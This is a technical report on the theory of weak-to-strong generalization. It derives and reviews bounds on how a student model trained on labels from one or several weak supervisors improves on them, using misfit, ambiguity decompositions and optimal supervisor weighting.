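Xu and colleagues work out a linear case to show that a student can reach its posterior mean teacher. Inputs have $d$ random features, and the supervisor is a linear function whose weights vary around a fixed mean with variance $B$. The student passes the inputs through a wide random layer and fits the output weights to $n$ weak labels by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. As $d$ grows with $n/d$ fixed at $\gamma < 1$, and the student becomes much wider still, the misfit approaches $B(1-\gamma)$ and the leftover approaches zero, so the student's gain approaches $B(1-\gamma)$.

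The $n$ labels determine the supervisor's weights in only $n$ of $d$ directions. A wide student reproduces those weights and predicts roughly zero in the other directions. The supervisors that could have produced this student agree with it in the $n$ directions and differ in the others, where their average is also roughly zero.

The example proves less about learning from weak supervisors than it may seem to, because the labels are nearly all noise relative to any fixed target of bounded size. The mean weights have bounded total size, so the average supervisor's labels shrink towards zero as $d$ grows, while an individual supervisor's labels keep a mean square of about $B$. A student that ignored the labels and always answered zero would gain the full $B$, which is more than the trained student gains, and each additional label lowers the trained student's gain.

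The result also does not imply that larger students gain more. Making the student larger removes the leftover but also reduces the misfit, and Xu and colleagues note that the gain settles at its minimum. In their experiments on product reviews, a Qwen student with 7 billion parameters ended with a lower loss than one with 14 billion.

### Does a panel approximate the posterior mean?

Nobody can compute the posterior mean teacher directly, because that would require finding every supervisor that could have led to the same student. Xu and colleagues suggest averaging several supervisors' labels instead. They trained five supervisors on separate parts of the review data, combined their predictions with a normalised geometric mean and trained students on the result. These students consistently had a lower test loss than students of single supervisors, mainly because their predictions varied less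 from run to run. The difference was smaller for larger students. Results on a dataset of Twitter posts were similar.

But averaging independently trained supervisors estimates the mean over *all* supervisors, $\mathbb{E}[g]$, which is not in general the mean over those that fit a particular student. In the table above, the overall mean is 10, while the posterior mean teacher of the student that answers 9 is 8. The two means are equal only if the student's answers carry no information about its supervisor's average label, but they normally do, because the student was trained on that supervisor's labels. An appendix to the paper has a version of the theorem for the overall mean, in which the misfit is the student's disagreement with a supervisor drawn independently of the student.

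The suggestion is right in one sense. Suppose a student reproduces a panel's averaged label exactly, and the panel's members all come from the same training procedure with different random samples. Given only the average, each member's expected label equals that average by symmetry. The student is then the posterior mean teacher if the supervisor is a randomly picked member. Its gain over the average member is the panel's ambiguity, and its gain over the averaged label is zero.

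The experiment therefore confirms that averaging helps, which the ambiguity decomposition predicts without relying on a posterior mean. It is weaker evidence that a student trained by one supervisor approaches its posterior mean teacher. The narrowing difference in loss is consistent with this, but two students can have the same loss and make different predictions. A more direct test would group many training runs by the student's answer and check whether the supervisors' labels average to that answer within each group.

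### Students that fit every weak label

All these bounds give the student's gain when some misfit remains, but the training objective penalizes misfit. With squared error, a small misfit keeps the student's error close to the supervisor's. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square distances from student to target and from supervisor to target differ by at most the root-mean-square distance between student and supervisor. If the supervisor's squared error is 4 and the misfit is 0.25, the supervisor is at distance 2 from the target and 0.5 from the student, so the student's squared error lies between 2.25 and 6.25, whereas with no misfit it would be exactly 4.

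Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a counterpart for forward KL:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[K(f,s)] - \mathbb{E}[K(f,g)]\,\big| \le C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[K(g,s)]}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and the student class need not be convex or contain the target. Because of the square root, the bound allows gains much larger than the misfit when the misfit is small, but as the misfit goes to zero, the student's error approaches the supervisor's.

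They then trained students for more epochs on the harmlessness data. The students' accuracy fell towards the supervisor's, and GPT-2-XL dropped below the 90.95% of its supervisor, GPT-2-Base. This is consistent with the bound, which limits how far the student's error can be above or below the supervisor's. But longer training improved the students' calibration (how well their confidence matched how often they were right), because the small supervisors were better calibrated than the large students.

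*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the limit to a broad family of losses that includes both directions of KL. It also covers finite samples, where the difference between the student's and the supervisor's errors is at most of the order of the square root of the training misfit, plus the same two fourth-root terms as in Charikar and colleagues' Theorem 2. All of these terms vanish when labels are unlimited and the student fits them perfectly. Yao and colleagues take this as a theoretical reason for early stopping, which ends training before the student has fitted all the labels.

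Training on weak labels can leave an error even when the student also has other data. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, treat alignment as a change in how often a model draws on each of several hidden concepts. The student fits a mixture of its original data and the weak labels. Both sources are biased relative to the target, and in general no weighting of the two recovers it, however much data there is.

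### Why misfit is not a training goal

Even if students need some misfit in order to gain, training for more of it can make them worse. The fourth student in the table above learned nothing and scores every essay 0. It has by far the largest misfit, 104, and is also by far the worst student. The projection theorem does not apply to this student, because the student does not minimise the misfit over its class. Theorem 4.1 does apply, but its leftover of 200 is larger than the misfit. The bound therefore allows a squared error of 100, which is exactly the student's error.

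What counts is where the student disagrees. On questions with two options, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right, and one that disagrees with a right supervisor must be wrong. So

$$\text{gain in accuracy} = \text{disagreement where the supervisor is wrong} - \text{disagreement where it is right},$$

with both terms measured as shares of all questions. A student that disagrees on 10% of questions could be anywhere from 10 points better than its supervisor to 10 points worse. For cross-entropy, Yao and colleagues give an equally exact identity: the gain is the average of $\ln(s/g)$, where $s$ and $g$ are the probabilities that student and supervisor give to the correct answer. Lower confidence in wrong answers therefore counts as a gain, and lower confidence in right answers as a loss.

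Early stopping can make a student's disagreement with its weak supervisor useful by confining it to the supervisor's mistakes. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove for a simplified learning problem with plenty of weak labels that, with high probability, there is a point in training at which the student fits every correctly labelled example and none of the mislabelled ones. A student that trains past this point may learn the mistakes too. The amount of misfit can't be used to find this point, because it keeps falling as the student fits more labels, right or wrong. Finding it requires clean labels or other information about the target.

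## What the combined bounds predict for more, and more varied, supervisors

The misfit bounds take the weak labels as given and compare the student's error with that of the labels' source. If a panel supplied the labels, averaging its predictions had already reduced the error by an amount equal to the ambiguity before training began. Adding this reduction to the one from training gives the student's total improvement over the average supervisor. None of the papers discussed so far adds the two, so the results below are derived here unless a source is named.

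### Pooled labels and the joint bound

Suppose every supervisor scores every training essay and the student trains on all the scores at once, so that each essay appears $m$ times with $m$ different labels. Krogh and Vedelsby's decomposition is true of any number in place of the target, including the score $h(x)$ that a candidate student would give:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \mathbb{E}[(h-g_j)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar g)^2] + \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \mathbb{E}[(g_j-\bar g)^2].$$

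The left side is the loss on the pooled labels, and the last term is the ambiguity. The ambiguity does not depend on $h$, so the function that minimises the pooled loss also minimises the misfit with the averaged label. Training on the pooled labels therefore produces the same student as training on the averaged label, whatever the student class. The student's *pooled misfit*, its mean squared disagreement with the individual labels, equals its misfit with the averaged label plus the ambiguity.

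Now assume a convex class that contains the target. The misfit theorem says that the student's error is below the averaged label's by at least the misfit, and the averaged label's error is below the average supervisor's by exactly the ambiguity. So

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \mathbb{E}[e_j^2]}_{\text{average supervisor's error}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s-f)^2]}_{\text{student's error}} \;\ge\; \text{ambiguity} + \text{misfit},$$

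with equality for a linear class. In the original four-essay example the ambiguity is 1.75 and the misfit 0.5, and the student's gain over the average supervisor is 2.25.

Computing the right side requires no clean labels. Since the student's error cannot be negative, the right side is also a lower bound on the average supervisor's squared error, and a higher one than the ambiguity alone. It does not measure how good the student is, because an error that the supervisors share and the student copies changes neither term.

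When a linear class misses part of the target, the gain over the average supervisor becomes

$$\text{ambiguity} + \mathbb{E}[\bar e_\perp^2] - A,$$

where $\bar e_\perp$ is the filtered part of the averaged label's error and $A$ is the squared error of the best function in the class. The misfit can then overstate what the student removed, as it did with one supervisor. The ambiguity still counts in full, because averaging takes place before the student's limitations matter.

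Having one randomly chosen supervisor label each essay takes fewer labels than having every supervisor label every essay. The expected loss is the same as the pooled loss, so with unlimited essays the student is the same too. With only $N$ essays, the supervisors' disagreement acts as label noise. For a linear student with $d$ adjustable coefficients, the standard regression formula gives an added error of roughly the ambiguity times $d/N$. With an ambiguity of 1, 100 coefficients and 10,000 essays, the added error is about 0.01.

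### Transmitted and filtered ambiguity

The joint bound measures the student's gain over the average supervisor. This gain includes the benefit of averaging the labels. Someone deciding whether to use a panel needs to know instead whether the student is better than it would have been with one supervisor.

For a linear class, the ambiguity splits in the same way as the errors do:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \mathbb{E}[(e_{j\parallel}-\bar e_\parallel)^2]}_{\text{transmitted ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \mathbb{E}[(e_{j\perp}-\bar e_\perp)^2]}_{\text{filtered ambiguity}}.$$

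Disagreement among supervisors is transmitted ambiguity if the student class can represent it and filtered ambiguity if it cannot. Li and Cai point out that training a linear learner on a mixture of label sets gives the same mixture of the students trained on each set alone. The ambiguity decomposition therefore applies to the students too. The student trained on the averaged labels has a lower error than the single-supervisor students have on average, by an amount equal to the transmitted ambiguity. By the same reasoning, filtered ambiguity lowers the misfit, but it does not change the student's error.

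For supervisors A and B in the four-essay example, the figures are:

| | A alone | B alone | Mean of the two | Averaged label | Reduction from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's error | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 (transmitted ambiguity) |
| Misfit | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 (filtered ambiguity) |
| Error of the labels | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 (ambiguity) |

Each entry in the bottom row is the sum of the two above it. Averaging reduces the labels' error by 1.75. The student benefits from 1.25 of that, because it would have dropped the other 0.5 even without averaging.

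Transmitted ambiguity is easy to measure by training one student per supervisor on the same inputs and computing how far the students' predictions lie from their mean. This requires no clean labels, because the target is the same for all the students and cancels in the differences. The result is exactly how much lower the error of a student trained on the averaged label is than the average error of those students. It doesn't show how far any of the students are from the target, or whether the best of them has a lower error than the one trained on the averaged label.

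The reduction in error equals the students' disagreement even when the target is outside the class. This equality also holds for other learners whose predictions are linear in the labels. Li and Cai list ridge regression and early-stopped gradient descent that starts from zero, provided the settings stay the same for every set of labels. The predictions of a fully fine-tuned network are not linear in the labels.

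Convexity alone does not guarantee that a student trained on averaged labels will beat the average of students trained on each supervisor separately. For example, suppose a student can give any score from 0 to 5, the target is 3, and two supervisors answer 8 and 2. Students trained separately answer 5 and 2, with squared errors of 4 and 1, which average 2.5. The averaged label is 5, so a student trained on it answers 5 and has a squared error of 4. The joint bound still holds, because the supervisors' average error of 13 minus their ambiguity of 9 is 4. The bound can therefore guarantee a gain over the supervisors' average error even when training on one supervisor picked at random would give a lower error on average.

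### Two panels that look the same

Standard measures of error diversity do not distinguish transmitted ambiguity from filtered ambiguity. Suppose essays are long or short and typed or handwritten, with all four combinations equally common. The correct score depends only on length, which is also all the student sees. The student's hypothesis class therefore contains every scoring rule based only on length, including the correct one.

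Let $u$ be a bias of one point in favour of long essays and against short ones, and $v$ the same bias in favour of typed essays and against handwritten ones. Each has a mean square of 1, and they are orthogonal. The student can represent $u$ and cannot represent $v$. Now compare two panels of two supervisors:

| Essay | Length-split panel: errors $u+v$ and $-u+v$ | Typing-split panel: errors $u+v$ and $u-v$ |
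|---|---|---|
| Long, typed | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Long, handwritten | 0 and −2 | 0 and 2 |
| Short, typed | 0 and 2 | 0 and −2 |
| Short, handwritten | −2 and 0 | −2 and 0 |

In the length-split panel, the supervisors have opposite biases about length and the same bias about typing. In the typing-split panel, they have opposite biases about typing and the same bias about length. Each supervisor is wrong by the same number of points on a given essay in both panels, and only the signs of one supervisor's errors differ.

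| | Length-split | Typing-split |
|---|---|---|
| Each supervisor's squared error | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation of their errors | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error of the averaged label | 1 | 1 |
| Error of a student trained on one supervisor | 1 | 1 |
| Transmitted ambiguity | 1 | 0 |
| Misfit with the averaged label | 1 | 0 |
| **Error of the student trained on the averaged label** | **0** | **1** |

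In the length-split panel, averaging cancels the length biases and leaves the bias about typing. The student drops that bias, so it ends up with no error. In the typing-split panel, averaging cancels the bias about typing and leaves the one about length, which the student copies, so the labels improve but the student doesn't. Li and Cai use the typing-split panel's errors as their example of a supervisor that is useful for the labels and redundant for the student. This report adds the length-split panel for comparison.

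The typing-split panel is another case where gain is the wrong measure of how much supervisors help. The student's gain over the labels it was trained on falls from 1 with one supervisor to 0 with two, although the student is exactly the same. Li and Cai prove that for a linear class and non-negative weights, no mixture of supervisors gives a larger gain over its own labels than the best single supervisor does, so averaging can't raise the highest available gain even when it makes the student perfect.

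Li and Cai prove that, given enough dimensions inside and outside the class, the student's error can be anywhere from $A$ to $A$ plus the squared error of the averaged label, even when every supervisor's squared error and the average product of every pair of errors are known. The two panels are at the ends of this range, since in the example $A$ is 0, the averaged label's error is 1, and the panels' students have errors of 0 and 1. A table of error correlations between judges cannot narrow the range, however accurate it is. Training one student on each supervisor does distinguish the panels, because the two students disagree about length in the length-split panel and are identical in the typing-split one.

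### The effect of number

To see what more supervisors of the same kind would add, write each error as $e_j = b + r_j$. Here $b$ is the shared error, and $r_j$ is a remainder drawn independently for each supervisor that averages to zero over possible supervisors on every input. The remainders in the averaged label shrink and $b$ stays, so for a linear class that contains the target

$$\text{expected student error} = \mathbb{E}[b_\parallel^2] + \frac{R_\parallel}{m},$$

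where $R_\parallel$ is the expected mean square of a remainder's transmitted part. If the class misses part of the target, add $A$. The error falls as $1/m$ towards a floor, and the floor is the part of the shared error that the student can represent.

Suppose the shared error has a mean square of 2, of which the student transmits half, and the remainders have a mean square of 4, of which it transmits a quarter.

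| Supervisors | Averaged label's error | Student's error | Gain over averaged label | Gain over average supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Going from one supervisor to two gives half of the improvement possible from adding supervisors, and going to five gives 80%. The labels improve much more than the student does. As supervisors are added, the student's gain over the averaged label falls while its gain over the average supervisor rises, so two experimenters with the same results could report opposite trends if they used different baselines.

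If a panel's transmitted errors all have the same variance and the same correlation $\rho_\parallel$, the formula for the effective number of supervisors applies with $\rho_\parallel$ in place of the ordinary correlation. The ordinary correlation is 0 in both essay panels, but $\rho_\parallel$ is −1 in the length-split panel and +1 in the typing-split one. Therefore, although Kohli estimates that nine judges amount to 2.18 independent ones, the effective number for a student learning from them could be higher or lower.

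Adding one particular supervisor follows the rule for equal weights given earlier, applied to transmitted errors. This can reverse the verdict based on the labels. Take a supervisor with error $u+v$ and add one with error $2v$, who judges length perfectly and is two points off on every essay because of the typing. The newcomer's squared error is 4, twice the first supervisor's. Averaging the two raises the error of the labels from 2 to 2.5 and cuts the student's from 1 to 0.25. (The vectors are Li and Cai's, though they let the weights vary.)

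The limited evidence from distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher that is usually larger, is consistent with this pattern. *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026) derives the case without shared error. It recommends teachers with different architectures and training pipelines because correlated errors weaken the effect. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) tested linear regression and neural networks on a dataset of Boston house prices. For both, averaging more responses from the teacher steadily reduced the variation between students, as a $1/m$ law would predict, and two responses were already a large improvement on one. But repeated responses from one teacher share all of its systematic errors, so this experiment tests only the term that falls with $m$, not the floor.

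A model from statistical physics has a similar term outside the assumptions made here. Ariosto, Garnier-Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous and Collective Learning in a Minimal Agent-Environment Model*, study linear classifiers that nobody supervises. Each repeatedly retrains on yes-or-no labels pooled from $T$ others, and the question is whether they come to recognise two hidden clusters in the data. With very strong regularisation and as many examples as dimensions, they succeed as long as the noise variance is below

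$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi/2 + 1/T} - 1},$$

which is about 1.66 for $T = 1$, 2.28 for $T = 2$ and 3.95 for unlimited $T$. When the data were not very noisy, however, pooling could prevent learning that a lone classifier managed. Randomly initialised classifiers gave conflicting labels that no linear rule could fit, and only stronger regularisation overcame this. The loss here is cross-entropy and the labels are all-or-nothing, so the case does not contradict the $1/m$ law. It does show that the law should not be carried over to such training without a check.

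### When the student removes the noise by itself

The split between transmitted and filtered error assumes unlimited weakly labelled inputs. With fewer inputs, a student also learns some of the error that its class cannot represent, because on a small sample that error can resemble a function in the class. Extra supervisors then help reduce filtered error too, until the student has enough data to remove it without them.

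Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, calculate how much data that takes. A supervisor fits a linear function of its features to $n$ true labels that contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Its useful features span $d_w$ dimensions and the student's span $d_s$, with an overlap of $d_{sw}$. The student then fits the supervisor's labels on $N$ new inputs. For Gaussian features, the variance that the label noise causes is

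$$\text{supervisor: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\,d_w, \qquad \text{student: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\Big(d_{sw} + \frac{d_s}{N}(d_w-d_{sw})\Big).$$

The student copies the noise in the shared dimensions, however many inputs it is trained on. Noise in the supervisor's other dimensions acts as random noise for the student, and a fit with $d_s$ coefficients retains only a fraction $d_s/N$ of random noise. In Dong and colleagues' example of recognising a car's make, the supervisor relies on the shape of the body and the student on the logo. The supervisor's mistakes about shapes are nearly unrelated to logos, so they average out over many cars.

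If $m$ supervisors of this kind are each trained on their own $n$ labels, their noise is independent and the student's variance is divided by $m$. The table uses the dimensions from one of Dong and colleagues' simulations ($d_w = 200$, $d_s = 100$, $d_{sw} = 10$). It gives variance in units of $\sigma^2/(n-d_w-1)$, so each supervisor's variance is 200.

| Weakly labelled inputs | Copied from shared dimensions | Left from other dimensions | Student's total, 1 supervisor | Student's total, 5 supervisors |
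|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 38 | 48 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19 | 29 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

With 500 inputs, four more supervisors remove 38 units of variance. With 10,000 inputs they remove fewer than 10, because the additional inputs have already removed most of the variance. In the dimensions that the student lacks, only the product $mN$ matters, so having one supervisor label twice as many inputs reduces variance as much as adding a second supervisor. In the shared dimensions, more supervisors reduce the variance but more inputs do not. If the overlap is 90 instead of 10, a student with 10,000 inputs has 91 units of variance, and four more supervisors would remove 73 of them.

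A larger panel of supervisors reduces label noise only if it brings in new clean labels, or features that respond differently to the old ones. Suppose 1,200 clean labels are available. One supervisor trained on all of them has a variance proportional to 1/999. If two supervisors train on 600 each, their average label has a variance proportional to 1/798, which is 25% higher. With four supervisors training on 300 each, the variance is about two and a half times as high as with one. If all the supervisors train on the same 1,200 labels and use the same features, they are identical, so averaging them does not reduce the variance.

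The discrepancy in the paper's title is between supervisor and student, and is separate from error diversity among supervisors. Supervisors could be nearly identical and all differ greatly from the student, or differ from each other and all share the student's features. In simulations, Dong and colleagues found that measured errors agreed with the formulas, and that a smaller overlap let the student recover more of the performance gap. When they estimated ages from photographs of faces, using one student and five different supervisors, the gap recovered was again closely related to these dimensions. These results apply where label noise dominates. In a simulation where the noise was about as small as the error caused by imperfect features, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

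Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, show how much noise one student can remove by studying how fast errors fall as the supervisor's number of clean labels $n$ grows. A supervisor with too little regularisation fits noise in so many directions that its error may not fall at all. A student with stronger regularisation, or fewer features, keeps only the directions that carry most of the target. Given enough weakly labelled inputs, the student's error can fall at the best rate any method could achieve.

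In one case their formulas cover, the student's error falls as $n^{-2/3}$ while the supervisor's stays constant. Ignoring constant factors, the student's error with 1,000 clean labels is 100 times smaller than the supervisor's. Averaging $m$ supervisors divides the noise by $m$, so matching that student would take about 100 supervisors, each with its own 1,000 clean labels. With a million clean labels each, it would take about 10,000 supervisors.

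Wu and colleagues prove that when the supervisor's regularisation and size are already optimal, the student loses its advantage and its error falls no faster than the supervisor's. A panel of badly regularised supervisors is therefore a poor use of money if a well-chosen student could correct the errors of one of them. When the supervisors are well tuned, the student has less to correct, but independent supervisors can still reduce the remaining noise.

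### Can the gain equal the sum of the misfits?

Charikar and colleagues suggested that combining several weak models might produce a gain close to the sum of their individual misfits. They compared this to a superhuman model that learns from many people and discards each one's flaws.

The length-split panel does this. A student trained on either supervisor alone has a misfit of 1, so the misfits sum to 2, and the student trained on the averaged label gains 2 over the average supervisor. The typing-split panel has the same individual misfits, but its student gains only 1.

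For a linear class that contains the target, the gain over the average supervisor is the *mean* of the individual misfits plus the transmitted ambiguity. The gain equals the sum of the misfits only if the transmitted ambiguity is $m-1$ times the mean misfit, and nothing in the training ensures this. The student discards each supervisor's filtered error whether or not there are other supervisors, and errors that it can represent cancel only if they point in different directions.

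A student also cannot gain more than the average supervisor's error, so the suggestion fails whenever the misfits add up to more than that. If ten equally accurate supervisors each have a misfit equal to a fifth of their error, the sum is twice the average error. The larger the panel, the smaller the individual misfits must be for the sum to be attainable. For a linear class, the gain measured from the averaged label is the mean misfit minus the filtered ambiguity, so it never exceeds the mean misfit.

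### What carries over to cross-entropy

The joint bound survives for classification if one combines the supervisors' probabilities by normalised geometric mean and trains the student with reverse KL. Let $c$ be that mean. The decomposition for KL again holds for any prediction $h$ in place of the target:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \mathbb{E}[K(h,g_j)] = \mathbb{E}[K(h,c)] + \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \mathbb{E}[K(c,g_j)].$$

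Training on the pooled labels with reverse KL is therefore the same as training on their geometric mean. If the class is convex and contains the target, Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem shows that the student's cross-entropy is lower than the supervisors' average by at least the KL ambiguity (the last term) plus the misfit $\mathbb{E}[K(s,c)]$.

In one example, two questions have identical features, so the student must give both the same probability of yes. One supervisor gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, and the other gives 0.97 and 0.5. The geometric means of the supervisors' probabilities are 0.897 for the first question and 0.75 for the second, and the student gives 0.836 for both. The ambiguity is 0.0981 and the misfit is 0.0194, for a total of 0.1175. The student's cross-entropy is lower than the supervisors' average by this total whether the correct answers are both yes or both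 no.

As with one supervisor, the guarantee does not cover ordinary cross-entropy training or a single logistic layer. The theorem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* applies to the geometric mean without requiring a convex class, but its leftover term remains.

The division into transmitted and filtered ambiguity has no exact counterpart under cross-entropy, because it requires a student that is linear in its labels. Li and Cai leave losses of this kind as an open problem. One can still train a student on each supervisor and measure how much the students disagree, but this is only a rough guide to what the panel adds. Majority votes have no ambiguity decomposition.

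### Predictions and their assumptions

The predictions below assume squared error and equal weights unless marked otherwise in the table. Predictions about a student's error also assume that training finds the exact minimum.

| Prediction | Further assumptions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels and averaged labels produce the same student | Every supervisor labels every input, or inputs are unlimited | Derived from Krogh and Vedelsby |
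| The gain over the average supervisor is at least ambiguity plus misfit | Convex class containing the target; unlimited inputs | Derived from Krogh and Vedelsby and Charikar and colleagues |
| The student beats the average single-supervisor student by the transmitted ambiguity | Student linear in its labels, with fixed settings | Derived from Krogh and Vedelsby and Li and Cai |
| Variety in errors that the student cannot represent does not help it | Linear class; unlimited inputs | Li and Cai |
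| The student's expected error falls as $1/m$ to a floor set by shared transmitted error | Linear class containing the target; independent remainders that average to zero; unlimited inputs | Derived here |
| More inputs can replace more supervisors, except for noise in features they share with the student | Linear models; Gaussian features; label noise dominates; separate clean labels for each supervisor | Derived from Dong and colleagues |
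| A student can improve the rate at which error falls, but not on an optimally tuned supervisor | Ridge regression on random features | Wu and colleagues |
| The gain over the average supervisor can equal the sum of the misfits | The sum is no larger than the average supervisor's error, and the transmitted ambiguity has exactly the right size | Suggested by Charikar and colleagues; limits derived here |
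| The joint bound also holds for cross-entropy | Geometric mean of the labels; reverse KL; convex class containing the target; unlimited inputs | Derived from Wood and colleagues and Mulgund and Pabbaraju |

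## Choosing and weighting supervisors for a given student

Most of the predictions so far are for equal weights. Someone with several supervisors can also weight some more than others, or leave some out. The Bates-Granger weights make the combined label as accurate as possible, but a student copies only part of the label's error, so the most accurate label isn't always the best one to train on. Li and Cai derive the weights that produce the best student, prove that nobody can find them from unlabeled data alone, and calculate how many clean labels it takes.

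### The error matrix and its two parts

Put the average products of the supervisors' errors into a matrix $\Sigma$, with entries $\Sigma_{jk} = \mathbb{E}[e_j e_k]$. The diagonal holds each supervisor's squared error, and the other entries show which supervisors err together. Unlike covariances, these entries include the supervisors' biases. For a linear student class, the matrix splits into a transmitted and a filtered part, just as the errors do:

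$$\Sigma = \Gamma_\parallel + \Gamma_\perp, \qquad (\Gamma_\parallel)_{jk} = \mathbb{E}[e_{j\parallel}e_{k\parallel}], \qquad (\Gamma_\perp)_{jk} = \mathbb{E}[e_{j\perp}e_{k\perp}].$$

Let $w$ be a list of weights that sum to one. The expression $w^\top \Sigma w$ is the sum of $w_j w_k \Sigma_{jk}$ over all pairs, which is the squared error of the combined label. With unlimited inputs,

$$\text{student's error} = A + w^\top \Gamma_\parallel w, \qquad \text{gain over the combined label} = w^\top \Gamma_\perp w - A,$$

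where $A$ is again the squared error of the best function in the class. The weights don't affect $A$, so the best student comes from minimising $w^\top \Gamma_\parallel w$. The solution is the Bates-Granger formula with $\Gamma_\parallel$ in place of $\Sigma$:

$$w = \frac{\Gamma_\parallel^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top \Gamma_\parallel^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

If the student filters out the same share of every entry of $\Sigma$, both formulas give the same weights. In general, though, the range given earlier for averaged labels applies to any weights, so the same $\Sigma$ is consistent with any student error from $A$ to $A + w^\top\Sigma w$. To show this, for any share $t$ between 0 and 1, we can add a set of errors inside the class with the matrix $t\Sigma$ to a set outside it with the matrix $(1-t)\Sigma$. Given enough dimensions to do this, the supervisors' error matrix is $\Sigma$ for every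 $t$, but the student's error is $A + t\,w^\top \Sigma w$. So if $A$ lies between zero and the combined label's error, knowing $\Sigma$, $w$ and $A$ exactly isn't enough to tell whether the student gains or loses.

### Accurate labels and useful labels

Li and Cai use two supervisors to show how much the two sets of weights can differ. The first has a transmitted squared error of 0.1 and a filtered squared error of 10. The second has a transmitted squared error of 1 and a filtered squared error of 0.1. All the errors are uncorrelated, and I take $A$ to be zero for simplicity.

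| Weights (first, second) | Combined label's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alone (1, 0) | 10.1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Second alone (0, 1) | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Equal (0.5, 0.5) | 2.8 | 0.28 | 2.53 |
| Best for the label (0.10, 0.90) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Best for the student (0.91, 0.09) | 8.36 | 0.09 | 8.27 |

Weighting by accuracy gives almost no weight to the first supervisor, whose labels have nine times the error of the second's. But the student learns nearly all of the second supervisor's error and almost none of the first's. The weights that make the combined label most accurate therefore leave the student with about nine times the error it could have had, and much more than equal weights would.

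The ratio would approach 11 as the first supervisor's filtered error grew, and it could grow without limit with a smaller transmitted error. With non-negative weights, however, the absolute loss never exceeds the largest transmitted error of any supervisor, which is 1 here. The ratio also leaves out $A$. If the class missed part of the target and $A$ were 2, the two students' errors would be 2.81 and 2.09.

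How much this matters in practice depends on how the supervisors' errors align with the student's features. Li and Cai simulated 2,000 panels of ten supervisors whose errors pointed in random directions. The student could represent 15 of the 60 dimensions, so it copied roughly a quarter of each supervisor's error. In these panels, a supervisor's accuracy was a fair guide to its value for the student (rank correlation 0.70). In another 2,000 panels, the copied share varied widely between supervisors and was often close to zero or one, and the correlation fell to 0.34. All the paper's experiments are synthetic, and nobody has measured which case is closer to real supervisors.

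The formulas above describe a student that finds the best fit in a linear class. Ridge regression and early stopping also shrink the student's predictions, and a supervisor's errors can partly offset that shrinkage. The best weights then come from the *students'* errors. To find them, we can train one student $s_j$ on each supervisor $j$, put the average products $\mathbb{E}[(s_j - f)(s_k - f)]$ into a matrix, and apply the Bates-Granger formula to it. As before, this requires squared error and a learner with fixed settings that is linear in its labels.

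### Why the largest gain is the wrong target

Choosing non-negative weights to maximize the gain, which is what weak-to-strong experiments report, selects just one supervisor because, as noted earlier, no mixture gains more than the best single supervisor. The gain grows with the mean square of the combined filtered error, and the mean square of a weighted average of errors is never larger than the largest mean square among them.

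The rule can select a bad supervisor. Suppose the first supervisor has a transmitted error of 10 and a filtered error of 11, the second has 0.1 and 1, and all four errors are uncorrelated. Training on the first supervisor reduces the error from 21 to 10, a gain of 11. Training on the second reduces it from 1.1 to 0.1, a gain of 1. The rule selects the first supervisor, but the best mixture gives that supervisor a weight of 0.01 and leaves the student with an error of 0.099, about 100 times lower than training on the first supervisor alone.

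The rule gives absurd results when weights can be negative. With weights of 11 and −10, the combined label has an error of 2,651 and the student has an error of 1,220, so the gain is 1,431. More extreme weights give larger gains because they increase the label's error faster than the student's.

### When another supervisor helps

Let $x$ be the transmitted error of the best mixture of the current supervisors, using non-negative weights, and let $h$ be a newcomer's transmitted error. If the newcomer gets a small weight $t$ and the others shrink to make room, the student's transmitted error becomes $(1-t)x + th$. Its mean square starts to change at the rate $2(\mathbb{E}[xh] - \mathbb{E}[x^2])$, so the newcomer helps if

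$$\mathbb{E}[xh] < \mathbb{E}[x^2].$$

Li and Cai prove that otherwise no reweighting with non-negative weights makes the new supervisor useful. The earlier test for whether to add a supervisor to the averaged label with a small weight has the same form but uses whole errors.

In the first example, adding a third supervisor always helps if its transmitted error is uncorrelated with those of the other two, no matter how inaccurate the supervisor is. Adding an exact copy of the first supervisor does not help, because both sides of the test then equal 0.091.

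The tests for the label and for the student can disagree. In the earlier example with essay length and typing, adding a newcomer with no length bias and twice the typing bias made the averaged label worse but the student better. If the newcomer's weight is $t$ instead of one half, then

$$\text{label's error} = 2 + 2t^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = (1-t)^2.$$

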